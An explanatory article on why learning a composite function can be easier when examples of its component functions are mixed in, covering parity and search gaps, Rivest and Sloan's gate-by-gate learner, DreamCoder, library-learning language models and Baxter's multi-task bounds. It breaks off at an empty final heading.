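# Compositional hierarchies in learning: why many related functions can be easier to learn than one

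## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote down. For some rules, learning several together is easier than learning one alone. A program that makes no progress on one rule can master it once examples of other, easier rules are added to the training data. This is surprising because learning several rules should be harder, since there are more examples to process and a single model has to fit all the rules.

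Panigrahy and Zhang claim in *The Mind Grows Circuits* (2012) that a function too hard to learn from its own examples can become learnable when those examples are mixed with examples of the simpler functions that make it up. Other kinds of extra data may not help, or may do harm.

### Functions made of other functions

A function is a rule that gives one output for each input. Adding is a function that gives 5 for the input (2, 3). Multiplying is also a function, and anyone who can add already knows most of what they need to multiply, because 3 × 4 is 4 + 4 + 4. Powers repeat multiplication in the same way. Here, adding is a *component*, a simpler function used as part of a more complex one. Multiplying is a *composite*, a function made by applying a few components to one another's outputs. The same function can play both roles, since multiplying is also a component of powers. A *hierarchy*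 is a set of functions in which each is either simple or a simple combination of functions lower in the set.

A learner that can add has only one thing left to discover about multiplying, namely that one number tells how often to add the other. A learner that cannot add faces a bare list, (2, 4) → 8, (3, 4) → 12, and has to find the pattern from nothing. (Multiplying small numbers is not really out of reach for anyone. The example shows the structure and not the difficulty.)

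According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), every function that a computer can compute efficiently breaks down into smaller functions that each depend on only a few inputs. Deep networks can represent such functions compactly, but according to the same paper, this does not guarantee that they can learn them efficiently. A function to be learned therefore usually has such parts, but the learner doesn't always get examples of them, because examples of the composite function show only its inputs and final outputs.

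### Learning by gradient descent

Most of the learners in this literature are neural networks. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes it as a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. Training starts from random parameters. A *loss function* measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, for instance by averaging the squared differences. The *gradient* of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. *Gradient descent* moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this, often many thousands of times. In practice, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole collection.

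The method is local. It makes whatever small change lowers the loss now, and it cannot work towards a part that would lower the loss only once other parts were in place.

A learner has learned a function when its error is low on examples it has not seen. Baxter (1994), in *Learning Internal Representations*, distinguishes this true error from the error on the training set, and points out that a procedure can bring the training error to zero by memorising the training set, without learning anything useful.

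### Arranging the examples

Let A, M and P stand for single examples of adding, multiplying and taking powers, and suppose we want the learner to learn to multiply. We can present the same examples to the learner in several ways.

| Arrangement | What the learner gets | A possible stream |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated training | Only examples of the one function wanted | M M M M M M M M M |
| Interleaved training | Examples of several functions, in no particular order | M A P A M P P M A |
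| Blocked training | One function at a time, each in its own stretch | P P P A A A M M M |
| Curriculum | A chosen order, usually from easy to hard | A A A A M A M M P |

Blocked training can also be a curriculum if a teacher arranges the blocks from easy to hard. But it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network's updates for one function overwrite the parameters that held the previous one. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, note that standard networks have this problem under blocked training but not under interleaved training. Panigrahy and Zhang's version of the claim concerns interleaved data, so it doesn't require a teacher to put the easy functions first.

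If examples of adding and multiplying are interleaved, the input (2, 4) appears sometimes with the answer 6 and sometimes with 8. No function can give both, and a network that minimises squared error on an even mixture would output 7, which is always wrong. The input therefore has to include a *context cue* that identifies which function the example belongs to. Panigrahy and Zhang use colours, with red pairs to be added and green pairs to be multiplied. Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021), in *One Network Fits All?*, write the same idea as a formula. They join a task code c to the ordinary input x and train a single network to compute g(c; x), which has to equal the function that c stands for, applied to x. The cue can also be implicit, as when each function's inputs lie in a separate region. The network must learn to use the cue, and Agarwala and colleagues prove that some ways of coding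 the task raise the number of examples needed.

The formula makes the cue part of the input, so a network trained on the mixture is learning a single function with a longer input. If the mixture makes learning easier, it does so because it includes inputs for which the right answer is simple to find, not because it contains more functions.

*Multi-task learning* means training one model on several tasks so that they share some of what it learns. The design with a cue is one form. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) uses another common layout, in which a shared trunk turns data on people's movements into an internal summary, and four small separate heads predict age, gender, income and number of children from it. Every example trains all four tasks at once, and the network needs no cue because each task has its own output.

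*Multi-Task Learning Based on Support Vector Machines and Twin Support Vector Machines* (2025) distinguishes multi-task learning, which treats all tasks alike, from transfer learning, which uses some tasks to help a chosen one. The claim about hierarchies falls between the two, because training treats all the functions alike but the hardest one is usually of most interest. The survey also warns of *negative transfer*, in which training on one task worsens performance on another. This can happen when unrelated tasks have to share a model.

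### Examples, computation and failed runs

"Easier to learn" can mean that a function has a lower *sample complexity*, which is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy. It can also mean that learning takes less computation, with fewer training steps or a smaller network. Finally, it can mean that fewer training runs fail. Training starts from random parameters, so one run may succeed while another that differs only in its starting point fails. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, call this last factor luck and treat it as a resource alongside data, network size and training time.

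These resources are partly exchangeable. If one run in ten succeeds, ten runs will produce one success on average, so more computation can make up for bad luck. Examples and computation can be much less exchangeable. A function can need few examples but a very large amount of computation to learn, and the claim depends on this.

Edelman and colleagues illustrate it with a light bulb. A hundred switches hang on a wall, and ten of them control the bulb. Flipping any one of those ten always changes the bulb's state (a function known as parity). The learner sees random settings of all the switches, each with the state of the bulb, and has to find the ten. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten switches from a hundred. Each record rules out half of the remaining wrong choices on average, so about 44 records are enough to leave roughly one candidate, and sixty make a mistake very unlikely.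 With a thousand switches, there are about fifteen billion times as many candidate sets, but the number of records needed rises only from 44 to about 78.

The records therefore determine the answer long before anyone can find it by trying the candidates. If the records contain no errors, slightly more than a hundred of them are enough for a shortcut, the textbook method of eliminating unknowns from equations. The shortcut fails if a fixed share of the records are wrong. Edelman and colleagues report that theorists believe no method that tolerates such errors does much better than going through all the sets.

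Researchers call this a statistical-computational gap, and it also occurs in problems that don't involve switches. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, gives the example of a random network in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is linked, except for a hidden group whose members are all linked to one another. In a network of a million points, exhaustive search could in principle find a hidden group of a little over 40. The fast methods now known need a group whose size is on the order of the square root of the number of points, which is a thousand here. Wein calls the range between those two sizes a "possible-but-hard" regime.

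Calling a problem "hard" usually means that nobody has found a fast method for solving it. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) considers systems of equations that state whether sums of unknown bits are odd or even, where some of the equations are wrong. Twice as many equations as unknowns are enough in principle to tell such a system from pure noise, but no fast method is known for part of the range of error rates and data sizes, and Bangachev leaves open whether one exists. Beliefs that a problem is hard can also turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables, is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts that researchers had derived many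 other hardness results from this hypothesis.

The evidence for a gap is stronger in the switches example, at least for neural networks. The gap has been proved for *statistical-query learners*, which use only approximate averages over the data and are a standard model of gradient descent. Discovering a better algorithm outside this class would not change this result.

Adding components makes the search much smaller. Suppose the room also has five small bulbs, each controlled by two of the ten switches, with no two small bulbs sharing a switch. The learner gets records of these bulbs too, with a cue that identifies the bulb in each record. A hundred switches give only 4,950 candidate pairs for each small bulb. Searching for all five pairs and then checking the 32 ways the large bulb could depend on the small ones takes fewer than 25,000 trials instead of 17 trillion.

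### What to count

In the bulb example, how much mixing appears to help depends on what is counted. The mixture cuts the number of large-bulb records needed in principle from 44 to about 5. But it raises the total number of records to about 66, because each small bulb takes a dozen or so. Measured in trials, the saving is very large. All of these figures are correct, so a report that mixing "needs fewer examples" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which examples.

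In work on multi-task learning, Baxter proved that under certain conditions, learning n tasks together divides the number of examples needed per task by n. If one task alone takes 1,000 examples, ten tasks learned together take 100 each, or 1,000 in total. That is 9,000 fewer than learning all ten separately, but no fewer than learning just one. Someone who wants only one task therefore benefits only if examples of the other nine are easier to obtain.

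Comparing training runs also requires choosing what to hold equal. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, train networks on a composite with and without its four components, using 2,000 examples of each function per batch. A mixed batch therefore has 10,000 examples and an isolated batch has 2,000. With a total budget of two billion examples, the mixed network gets 200,000 updates and is trained on 400 million examples of the composite, while the isolated network gets a million updates and is trained on two billion. Matching the total number of examples favours isolated training, at least in updates and examples of the composite, so a better result from the mixed network would be substantial evidence that the components help. Matching the number of updates would give the mixed network five times as much data.

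When the program generates fresh examples for each batch, which is easy for artificial tasks, the number of examples grows with the amount of computation. A run that ends sooner therefore uses less of both, but this does not show that fewer examples would have been enough in principle. If no isolated run succeeds before the experimenter stops it, the comparison gives only a lower limit on the saving.

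Examples of the components are hints, and a learner with hints will do better, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. This is also a practical problem when someone has to pay to label the extra examples. But in the switches example, 60 good records of the large bulb already determine the answer, and the hints only make it feasible to find. The claim is most interesting when the hints add no information in this way, and when the mixture still does better after the component examples are counted against it.

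### Combinations absent from training

In the cases discussed so far, the training data include examples of the composite. *Compositional generalisation*, by contrast, means performing correctly on combinations that were absent from training but whose components are known. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a model trains on the commands "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", and is tested on "jump twice and turn left". The words and the rules for joining them are familiar, and only the combination is new. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) formally requires that any combination that can occur in the test have zero probability of occurring in training. If the test can include small blue cubes, the training set may contain small objects, blue objects and cubes,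 but no small blue cubes.

New combinations can also be longer than those seen in training. *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles built from simple transformations of objects on a grid, includes two tests for models trained on single transformations and some pairs. One uses unseen pairs, and the other uses chains of three transformations. The claim about mixed training does not imply that a model will succeed at either. A network could learn to multiply far sooner because it was also trained on addition, and still need examples of each new composite function.

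## Circuits and programs built from parts already learned

A Boolean circuit turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer by passing them through gates. Each gate combines two values, for instance with AND or OR, so a circuit is a hierarchy of gates. In 1984 Leslie Valiant gave strong evidence that no efficient method can learn every circuit of moderate size from examples of its inputs and final outputs. The evidence assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most researchers believe. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) avoided this difficulty by using a teacher who breaks the circuit into gates and teaches one gate per lesson.

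### One gate per lesson

Their example is a simplified version of the US tax rule on who counts as a taxpayer's dependant. Seven facts about a person decide the matter, and the teacher breaks the rule into seven gates:

| Lesson | The gate is true if |
|---|---|
| 1 | the taxpayer provides more than half of the person's support AND the person filed no joint return |
| 2 | the person is the taxpayer's child OR parent |
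| 3 | the person is under 19 OR in college |
| 4 | the person's income is below $1,900 AND gate 2 is true |
| 5 | the person is the taxpayer's child AND gate 3 is true |
| 6 | gate 4 OR gate 5 is true |
| 7 | gate 1 AND gate 6 are true |

In each lesson the learner sees randomly drawn people, each with the seven facts and a label for that lesson's gate. The people are drawn from the same distribution in every lesson, so the teacher can't make a lesson easier by choosing convenient ones.

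The learner knows that each gate combines two of the facts or earlier gates, either of which may be negated. A formula in He's (2017) lecture notes, *Hierarchical Concept Learning*, gives 170 such combinations in the first lesson and 626 in the last, or 2,646 over all seven. A learner with examples of the final rule alone, searching for all seven gates at once, would have about 590 quadrillion combinations to search, because the seven numbers are multiplied instead of added.

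The teacher could make the task even easier by labelling all seven gates for every person, and neural networks can also learn circuits from these labels. Rivest and Sloan thought this was too much help. In their version, the learner gets only the current gate's label and must work out the values of earlier gates using what it learned in earlier lessons.

### Why the learner may say "I don't know"

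Relying on earlier lessons is risky because a learner that has seen only a sample of people may have learned an earlier gate slightly wrong. Suppose gate 7 is true of some person because gates 1 and 6 are both true, but the learner's versions of those gates both come out false. The correct formula for gate 7 then seems to contradict the label, so the learner rejects it and picks a wrong one. This error carries into later gates, where the learner makes more errors.

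In Rivest and Sloan's solution, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples instead of choosing one. If the sample for lesson 3 includes no college students of 19 or over, and nobody under 19 who filed a joint return, then "under 19 or in college" and "under 19 and filed no joint return" both fit all the examples, so the learner keeps both. The two formulas agree on a 16-year-old who filed no joint return, but they disagree on a 20-year-old student, so for that student the learner answers "I don't know".

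As long as the labels are right, the correct formula is always on the list, so when all the formulas on the list agree on an answer, that answer is correct. In later lessons, the learner uses only the examples on which the formulas within each earlier list agree. Its values for the earlier gates are then correct on every example it uses, so it can't mistakenly discard the correct formula for the new gate.

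Rivest and Sloan call a learner *reliable* if it never gives a wrong yes or no. A learner that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable, so they also require it to be *useful*, meaning that with high probability it outputs "I don't know" on at most a small share ε of inputs. They prove that this learner is both reliable and useful for any circuit, in time that grows only polynomially with the circuit's size.

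The proof divides ε, the share of inputs on which the learner may be unsure, among the gates and their candidates. If a gate has at most K candidates, and each remaining candidate is wrong on at most a share ε′ of inputs, then the candidates disagree on at most Kε′ of inputs. Over s gates the learner is unsure on at most sKε′, so setting ε′ = ε/(sK) is enough. Doubts from different gates at most add up, and they never turn into wrong answers. The learner also knows which gate caused its doubt, and can ask the teacher for more examples of that gate.

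A polynomial number of examples can be large. For a circuit with a hundred inputs and a hundred gates, with ε at 5% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about six billion usable examples per lesson, mostly because it divides ε by K. This is still far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ possible inputs.

Suppes and Takahashi (1996), in *Hierarchical Learning of Boolean Functions*, count the examples needed by a learner that already knows how the gates are connected. Each gate may be any function of its inputs, and the learner has to get every case right. With eight inputs feeding a tree of seven two-input gates, the learner must see all 256 input patterns if it doesn't use the hierarchy. Learning the gates one at a time takes four patterns each, or 28 in total, and learning all the gates on a level at once takes 12. If the patterns are drawn at random, with repeats, the expected numbers are about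 1,570 without the hierarchy and 58 with the gates taught one at a time.

Here the hierarchy saves examples as well as computation, because the learner assumes nothing about the whole function and so can't infer any untested case. But a hierarchy can also require more examples. Suppes and Takahashi describe seven gates built on only two inputs, where teaching the function gate by gate takes 28 examples and teaching it whole takes 4, one for each case.

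### Interleaved examples and no teacher

In Rivest and Sloan's method, the teacher has to know the circuit and choose the order of the lessons. Panigrahy and Zhang's method requires neither. Its examples arrive interleaved, and each has a colour in place of a lesson number. The learner first learns the functions at the lowest level, then uses them to learn those at the second level, and so on upwards.

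The learner doesn't need to be told which colours are at the lowest level. For every colour, it can try short combinations of what it already has. Some colours will fit, and it can return to the others when their parts are available. Learning therefore goes from simple to complex whatever order the data comes in.

The argument is informal, with no theorem or experiment to support it. Panigrahy and Zhang don't work out how many examples the learner needs, or what happens if it accepts a wrong explanation at the lowest level and builds on it. They suggest trying frequently used functions first, and turning a fragment that several functions share into a function of its own.

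### Counting the search

A small example shows how much searching such a learner could avoid. Suppose there are ten primitive operations, such as "add 3" or "reverse the digits", and the learner must find a function that applies eight of them in a row. There are 10⁸, or 100 million, possible chains.

Now suppose the stream also contains examples of the chain's four two-step parts and its two four-step parts, each with its own colour. The learner looks only for pairs:

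- Each two-step part is one of 10 × 10 pairs, so the four of them take 4 × 100 = 400 candidates.
- The learner now has 14 functions, and the two four-step parts take 2 × 14² = 392 candidates.
- With 16 functions, the full chain takes 16² = 256 candidates.

The total is 1,048 candidates if the learner knows which colours to try first. Without a teacher to tell it, the learner can try all seven colours in the first round, the three that are left in the second and the last one in the third. This takes 700 + 588 + 256 = 1,544 candidates, about 500 more.

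An incomplete hierarchy also helps:

| Parts in the stream besides the full chain | Candidates to try |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000,000 |
| The four two-step parts | 400 + 14⁴ = 38,816 |
| The two four-step parts | 20,000 + 12² = 20,144 |
| All six | 1,048 |

These numbers depend on three assumptions. The stream has to contain the parts, the learner has to be able to test a candidate by running it on the inputs and comparing the results with the outputs, and there have to be few false matches (wrong candidates that happen to fit the examples). A false match at the bottom would put a wrong part in the library, and everything built on it would fail. Rivest and Sloan's lists solve this problem.

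If outputs are yes or no and a wrong candidate gives the correct output half the time, about 34 examples of the full chain are enough to identify it among the hundred million candidates with less than a 1% chance of a false match. Applying the same 1% limit to each function in the mixture takes about 100 examples in total. As with the light bulbs, the mixture needs more examples but far fewer trials.

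The comparison with 100,000,000 also overstates the mixture's advantage, because a clever learner wouldn't try every chain. If each operation can be undone, the learner can work four steps forwards from the input and four steps backwards from the output, and look for a place where the two meet. That takes about 20,000 chains without using any parts, so the saving from the parts shrinks from about 95,000-fold to about 19-fold.

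Useless functions in the library make the search longer. Adding 84 of them to the 16 above would increase the number of candidates in the last step from 256 to 10,000. A practical system therefore has to choose which functions to keep and which to try first.

### DreamCoder

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) is a system that learns to solve problems by writing programs. It starts with a basic programming language and a set of tasks, typically 100 to 200, each specified by a few examples. It then repeats a cycle of three stages named after waking and sleeping.

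When "awake", DreamCoder takes a random batch of tasks and searches for programs that solve them, trying the most probable programs first. In the first "sleep" stage, it compresses the solutions by looking for fragments that several programs share. It adds a fragment to its library if this makes the library and the programs shorter overall. The shared part is often hidden. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list may have little code in common with one that subtracts 1 from every number. DreamCoder therefore rewrites each program in many equivalent ways, some of which reveal a common operation, "do this to every element". This example has about 10¹⁴ rewritings, which DreamCoder can search in minutes using a data structure that stores shared pieces only once.

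In the second sleep stage, DreamCoder trains a neural network to guess which library functions a task will need. A couple of hundred tasks are too few to train a network well, so DreamCoder also makes up its own tasks ("dreams") by combining library functions at random.

Ellis and colleagues note that the difficulty of the search is roughly breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. The library built in one sleep stage makes programs shorter but adds choices, and the neural network trained in the other cuts down the choices.

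Ellis and colleagues use sorting as their main illustration of DreamCoder. From 109 tasks on lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list. It used filtering to find the largest number, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. The finished program makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written in the starting language, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

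This number is a better guide to the size of the search than to how DreamCoder compares with other methods, since nobody would use brute force on such a problem. On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. The best general-purpose competitor had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% under the same conditions.

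Ellis and colleagues tested the system without its library and, separately, without its neural network. On two kinds of task, drawing pictures and planning how to build block towers, the full system solved nearly all the test problems, while neither reduced version ever solved more than 60%. Across all the domains, runs with deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79).

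All three versions had the same tasks, so comparing them tests the value of storing parts, not of having related tasks. Another baseline, the closest to isolated training, searched for each program separately in the starting language for up to 24 hours. DreamCoder solved at least as many problems as the best alternative in every domain.

DreamCoder needs a suitable collection of tasks, though it doesn't need a teacher to order them. According to Ellis and colleagues, the tasks should range from easy to hard, and the same parts should be useful throughout. Parts learned from easy list problems, for example, wouldn't help with hard graph problems.

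How a system chooses its parts matters too. In one experiment, DreamCoder started from little more than the Lisp language of 1959 and learned to solve 20 introductory programming exercises, building a library of 11 functions. Its predecessor, EC², which compresses programs in a simpler way, built 14 functions that were less general and failed on the harder exercises. DreamCoder took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time, so learning even basic parts from scratch can take a lot of computation.

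### Language models that keep libraries

A language model can write a program directly instead of searching through millions of candidates. Several groups have given such models a library in the hope of similar benefits. LEGO-Prover writes formal mathematical proofs and stores lemmas, which are small proved results that later proofs can use. TroVE answers mathematics questions by writing Python programs and stores helper functions. In the reported results, both systems were more accurate with a library than without one.

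In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether LEGO-Prover and TroVE used what they had stored. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two. TroVE ended up with 15 functions after 3,201 questions and reused them in only three correct answers. Without its library but with the same number of attempts, TroVE was more accurate on three of the four question types tested.

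In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) attribute most of the reported gains to extra computation. They estimate that an attempt by LEGO-Prover uses about six times as much computation as one by a simpler method that has no library, and 14 times as much with one of the models. With GPT-4o and equal numbers of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%. With equal computation, the figures were 23.8% and 23.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

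Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, found much the same for TroVE. In the original comparison, TroVE scored 20% and the same model without a library scored 12%. The model without a library reached 24% when it was allowed as many attempts as TroVE. TroVE rose to 25% after the researchers corrected an error in how it selected its final answer, but the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant.

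These systems hardly used their parts, so their results aren't evidence against learning from parts. There may have been little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked through the mathematics questions and tentatively concluded that they were too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what they had in common. One of the two functions that TroVE did reuse tests whether a number is prime, which the model could easily have written again. DreamCoder began with almost nothing, so each new part let it find more programs, whereas a language model begins with a huge stock of parts.

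Using a library also takes effort. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on a library of formal proofs about numerical algorithms, points out that an AI agent may spend more effort finding a relevant result and working out how to apply it than proving it again.

More recent systems have had better results. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) returns to DreamCoder's idea of choosing by compression. It modifies ReGAL, an existing system that builds libraries with a language model, to propose five libraries instead of one and keep the one that makes the code shortest. The new version solved more unseen problems than ReGAL, although the problems were very simple, such as drawing shapes and rewriting dates. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) describes EvoLib, whose library starts with functions for particular tasks and gradually moves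 to more general ones. EvoLib improves in fewer attempts than methods that only sample answers repeatedly, but each round takes one or two extra calls to the model, so comparing by attempts slightly overstates its advantage.

The most careful test so far is by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*. They had language models write programs to control simulated robots, with and without a library carried over from earlier tasks, and gave both versions the same time on each task. The effect depended on how well a model did without the library:

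| Success rate without a library | Average gain from the library |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 3.0 points |
| 30% to 80% | 12.0 points |
| Above 80% | 0.9 points |

Strong models had little left to gain, while weak ones saved little worth using and rarely used what they saved. This fits the earlier examples, in which a learner has to solve some of the easier tasks before it has parts to build with.

In one case the model Kimi K3 had to write a program to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library, its program gripped the banana at the wrong angle and failed all ten tests. With a library, its program passed all ten by using a routine from an earlier banana task that found the banana's long axis and gripped across it. In general, routines for gripping and control carried over to new tasks and even to a different simulator, but complete solutions to particular tasks didn't.

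The library's quality also mattered. On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one built by another model. Wang and colleagues found that mistakes saved in a library carry over to later tasks along with the useful routines. These agents have no safeguard like Rivest and Sloan's lists to prevent a wrong part from causing errors in what they build on it.

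## Tasks that share a representation, and tasks that interfere

DreamCoder keeps its parts in a library and calls them by name. When a neural network learns several tasks, the tasks usually share a trunk of lower layers instead of a library, along with the internal summary of the input that the trunk produces. Baxter calls this summary a *representation*, and he worked out how many fewer examples the tasks need when they share one.

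For a program that learns to recognise only the handwritten digit 1, the best representation is a single value that is "yes" for every image of a 1 and "no" for everything else. With that representation the program would need only an example or two, but it would be no better at recognising a 2 or a letter A. Baxter concludes that examples of one character don't contain enough information to determine a good representation for characters in general, so the learner has to see many characters.

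### Examples per task

In Baxter's model, the function for each task has the form g(f(x)). The representation f is the same for all tasks, and each task has its own output function g. The learner gets m examples of each of n tasks, and has to choose one f and n different gs. Baxter proves that it is enough for m to be on the order of

a + b/n

where a is the capacity of the set of output functions the learner can choose from, and b is the capacity of the set of representations. Capacity measures how many really different functions a set contains, on a logarithmic scale. For a neural network it is roughly proportional to the number of adjustable parameters, so b is large if the shared layers are large.

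Examples from every task help to determine f, so the shared part of the number of examples needed per task is divided by n. The task-specific part isn't divided, because an example of one task gives no information about another task's g.

Suppose a is 10 and b is 1,000:

| Tasks learned together | Units of data per task | Total | Total if learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
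| 10 | 110 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 | 1,010,000 |

With 100 tasks, each needs about a fiftieth of the data it would need alone, so all of them together need about twice as much as one task learned alone. The n-fold saving mentioned earlier occurs when a is close to zero. If there is nothing to learn in the shared part, b is zero and learning the tasks together saves no data.

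Each unit of capacity in the bound corresponds to many examples. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) restates the bound with explicit constants. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, and we want the average error on new examples to be within 0.1 of the average training error, with 95% confidence. With capacities of 10 and 1,000, the formula gives about 6.5 million examples for one task alone and about 130,000 per task for 100 tasks learned together. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, and real networks usually need far fewer.

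The general form of the bound is more reliable than its constants. In a later paper, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Baxter proved a matching lower bound for one kind of network with yes-or-no outputs. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, any learner given fewer than a + b/n examples per task will fail on some set of n tasks.

The bound limits only the difference between training error and true error. It doesn't guarantee low training error, which depends on whether a good f exists and whether the training method finds it. Needing fewer examples would not have helped much with the light switches, where the difficulty was in the search. Baxter mentions the effect of related tasks on computing time as a separate line of enquiry.

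The tasks in this model share one layer, but none is a component of another, so they also don't form a hierarchy of the kind described so far. For example, recognising a 1 is not a step in recognising a 2. A benefit from training on many tasks therefore isn't in itself evidence that the learner built complex functions out of simpler ones.

### Enough variety to fix the representation

A representation learned on some tasks may also help with later ones. Baxter assumes that all tasks, old and new, are drawn at random from the same source, which he calls the environment. Under this assumption, a new task needs only about a units of data if the number of training tasks is on the order of b. In the example above, training on 1,000 tasks takes 11,000 units. Each new task then needs 10 units instead of 1,010, so 11 new tasks save as much data as the training used.

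The bound seems to greatly overestimate the number of tasks needed. Baxter reports an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 others. The features had several hundred thousand parameters, so the bound would have required hundreds of thousands of tasks.

A smaller experiment shows what can go wrong with too few tasks. Baxter trained networks on a ring of ten pixels in which a block of one to four neighbouring pixels was lit. The tasks were the 14 yes-or-no functions that depend only on the block's length, so a good representation has to ignore the block's position and separate the four lengths. A network trained on a single function learned to ignore position, but in one such network blocks of one and two pixels had almost the same representation, because its training didn't require it to separate them. Networks trained on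 more functions separated all four lengths clearly.

Having many tasks doesn't solve this problem if they are all alike. A hundred functions that treat one-pixel and two-pixel blocks the same would leave the same gap. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, therefore replace the random choice of tasks with an explicit condition on their diversity. Take any representation f′ that the learner might end up with instead of the right one, and let each task use the output function that suits f′ best. Using f′ adds some error to each task. The training tasks are diverse if, for every f′,

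(largest added error on a new task) ≤ (average added error on the training tasks) / ν + ε

where ν is a positive number and ε is a small allowance. In other words, a representation that would fail on a new task must already show up as a worse fit on the training tasks.

Suppose the right representation consists of ten features, and each of ten training tasks depends on a different one. If f′ omits one feature, error increases on one of the ten training tasks. A new task that depends only on that feature has ten times the average added error, so ν is about 0.1. If none of the training tasks used the feature, the average added error would be zero but the new task would still fail, and no value of ν would satisfy the condition with a small ε.

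When the condition holds, learning the representation from t tasks takes a total of about b + ta units, and a new task takes about a. The first total is the same as Baxter's, but the number of tasks no longer has to be on the order of b. More data on the same few tasks is no substitute for diversity. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) makes this point about models that learn from examples in their input: with unlimited data on a few tasks, the error on those tasks goes to zero, but a new task may benefit little. (Diversity can also shorten training, which is a separate effect.)

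### Sixty-six pairs of algorithms

In Baxter's bound, adding tasks never increases the number of examples needed per task, but in practice it can. Baxter warned that grouping too many tasks as "related" could be harmful, and noted that relatedness depends on which representations the learner can choose from.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning*, tested this on twelve standard algorithms for graphs (networks of nodes joined by links). They fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, a small language model, to write out the algorithms' steps on ten-node graphs, training it on each algorithm alone and on each of the 66 possible pairs. Joint training improved sample complexity in 34 of the 66 pairs.

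That is almost exactly what coin tosses would give, so two algorithms don't help each other merely because both are about graphs. Pairing could still have an effect, since large gains and large losses could balance out. The comparison also averages over the two algorithms in a pair, so one may have gained at the other's expense.

One of the pairs that gained was breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford. Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a starting node, visiting all its neighbours before going further. Bellman-Ford finds the shortest route to every node by repeatedly checking whether a route through a neighbour would be shorter. Depth-first search, by contrast, follows one path as far as it goes before turning back. Li and colleagues give an example with five nodes, starting from node 1:

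| Step | Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach node 2 from node 1 | Reach node 2 from node 1 |
| 2 | Reach node 3 from node 1 | Reach node 4 from node 2 |
| 3 | Reach node 4 from node 2 | Reach node 5 from node 4 |
| 4 | Reach node 5 from node 2 | Reach node 3 from node 5 |

Across the training graphs, breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford share 75% of these labels, while depth-first search shares 30% with each of them. Training breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford together gave error rates 4.8% lower on average than training each alone.

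For Bellman-Ford with depth-first search, the reported difference is 12.1%, but its direction is unclear. Li and colleagues introduce this pair as a contrast to the previous one, yet write that training *alone* gave the higher error. Taken literally, this means the dissimilar pair gained more from joint training than the similar one. They probably meant that joint training was worse, since they argue throughout the paper that depth-first search interferes with the other two.

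*MINAR* (2026) describes a small network trained on the pair that helps, Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search reachability. The part of the network that computed reachability was almost identical to the part that ran Bellman-Ford. This overlap makes sense because a node that has a shortest route from the start is also reachable from it. One task contains most of the other, so the pair is closer to a component and a composite than Baxter's characters are.

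Learning similar algorithms together doesn't always help, though. Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest routes, and Prim's algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. Both work by repeatedly adding the best available next step. Li and colleagues found that a network needed more examples to get its error below 1% when it learned the two together than when it learned one alone. They did not determine why.

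### Conflicting gradients

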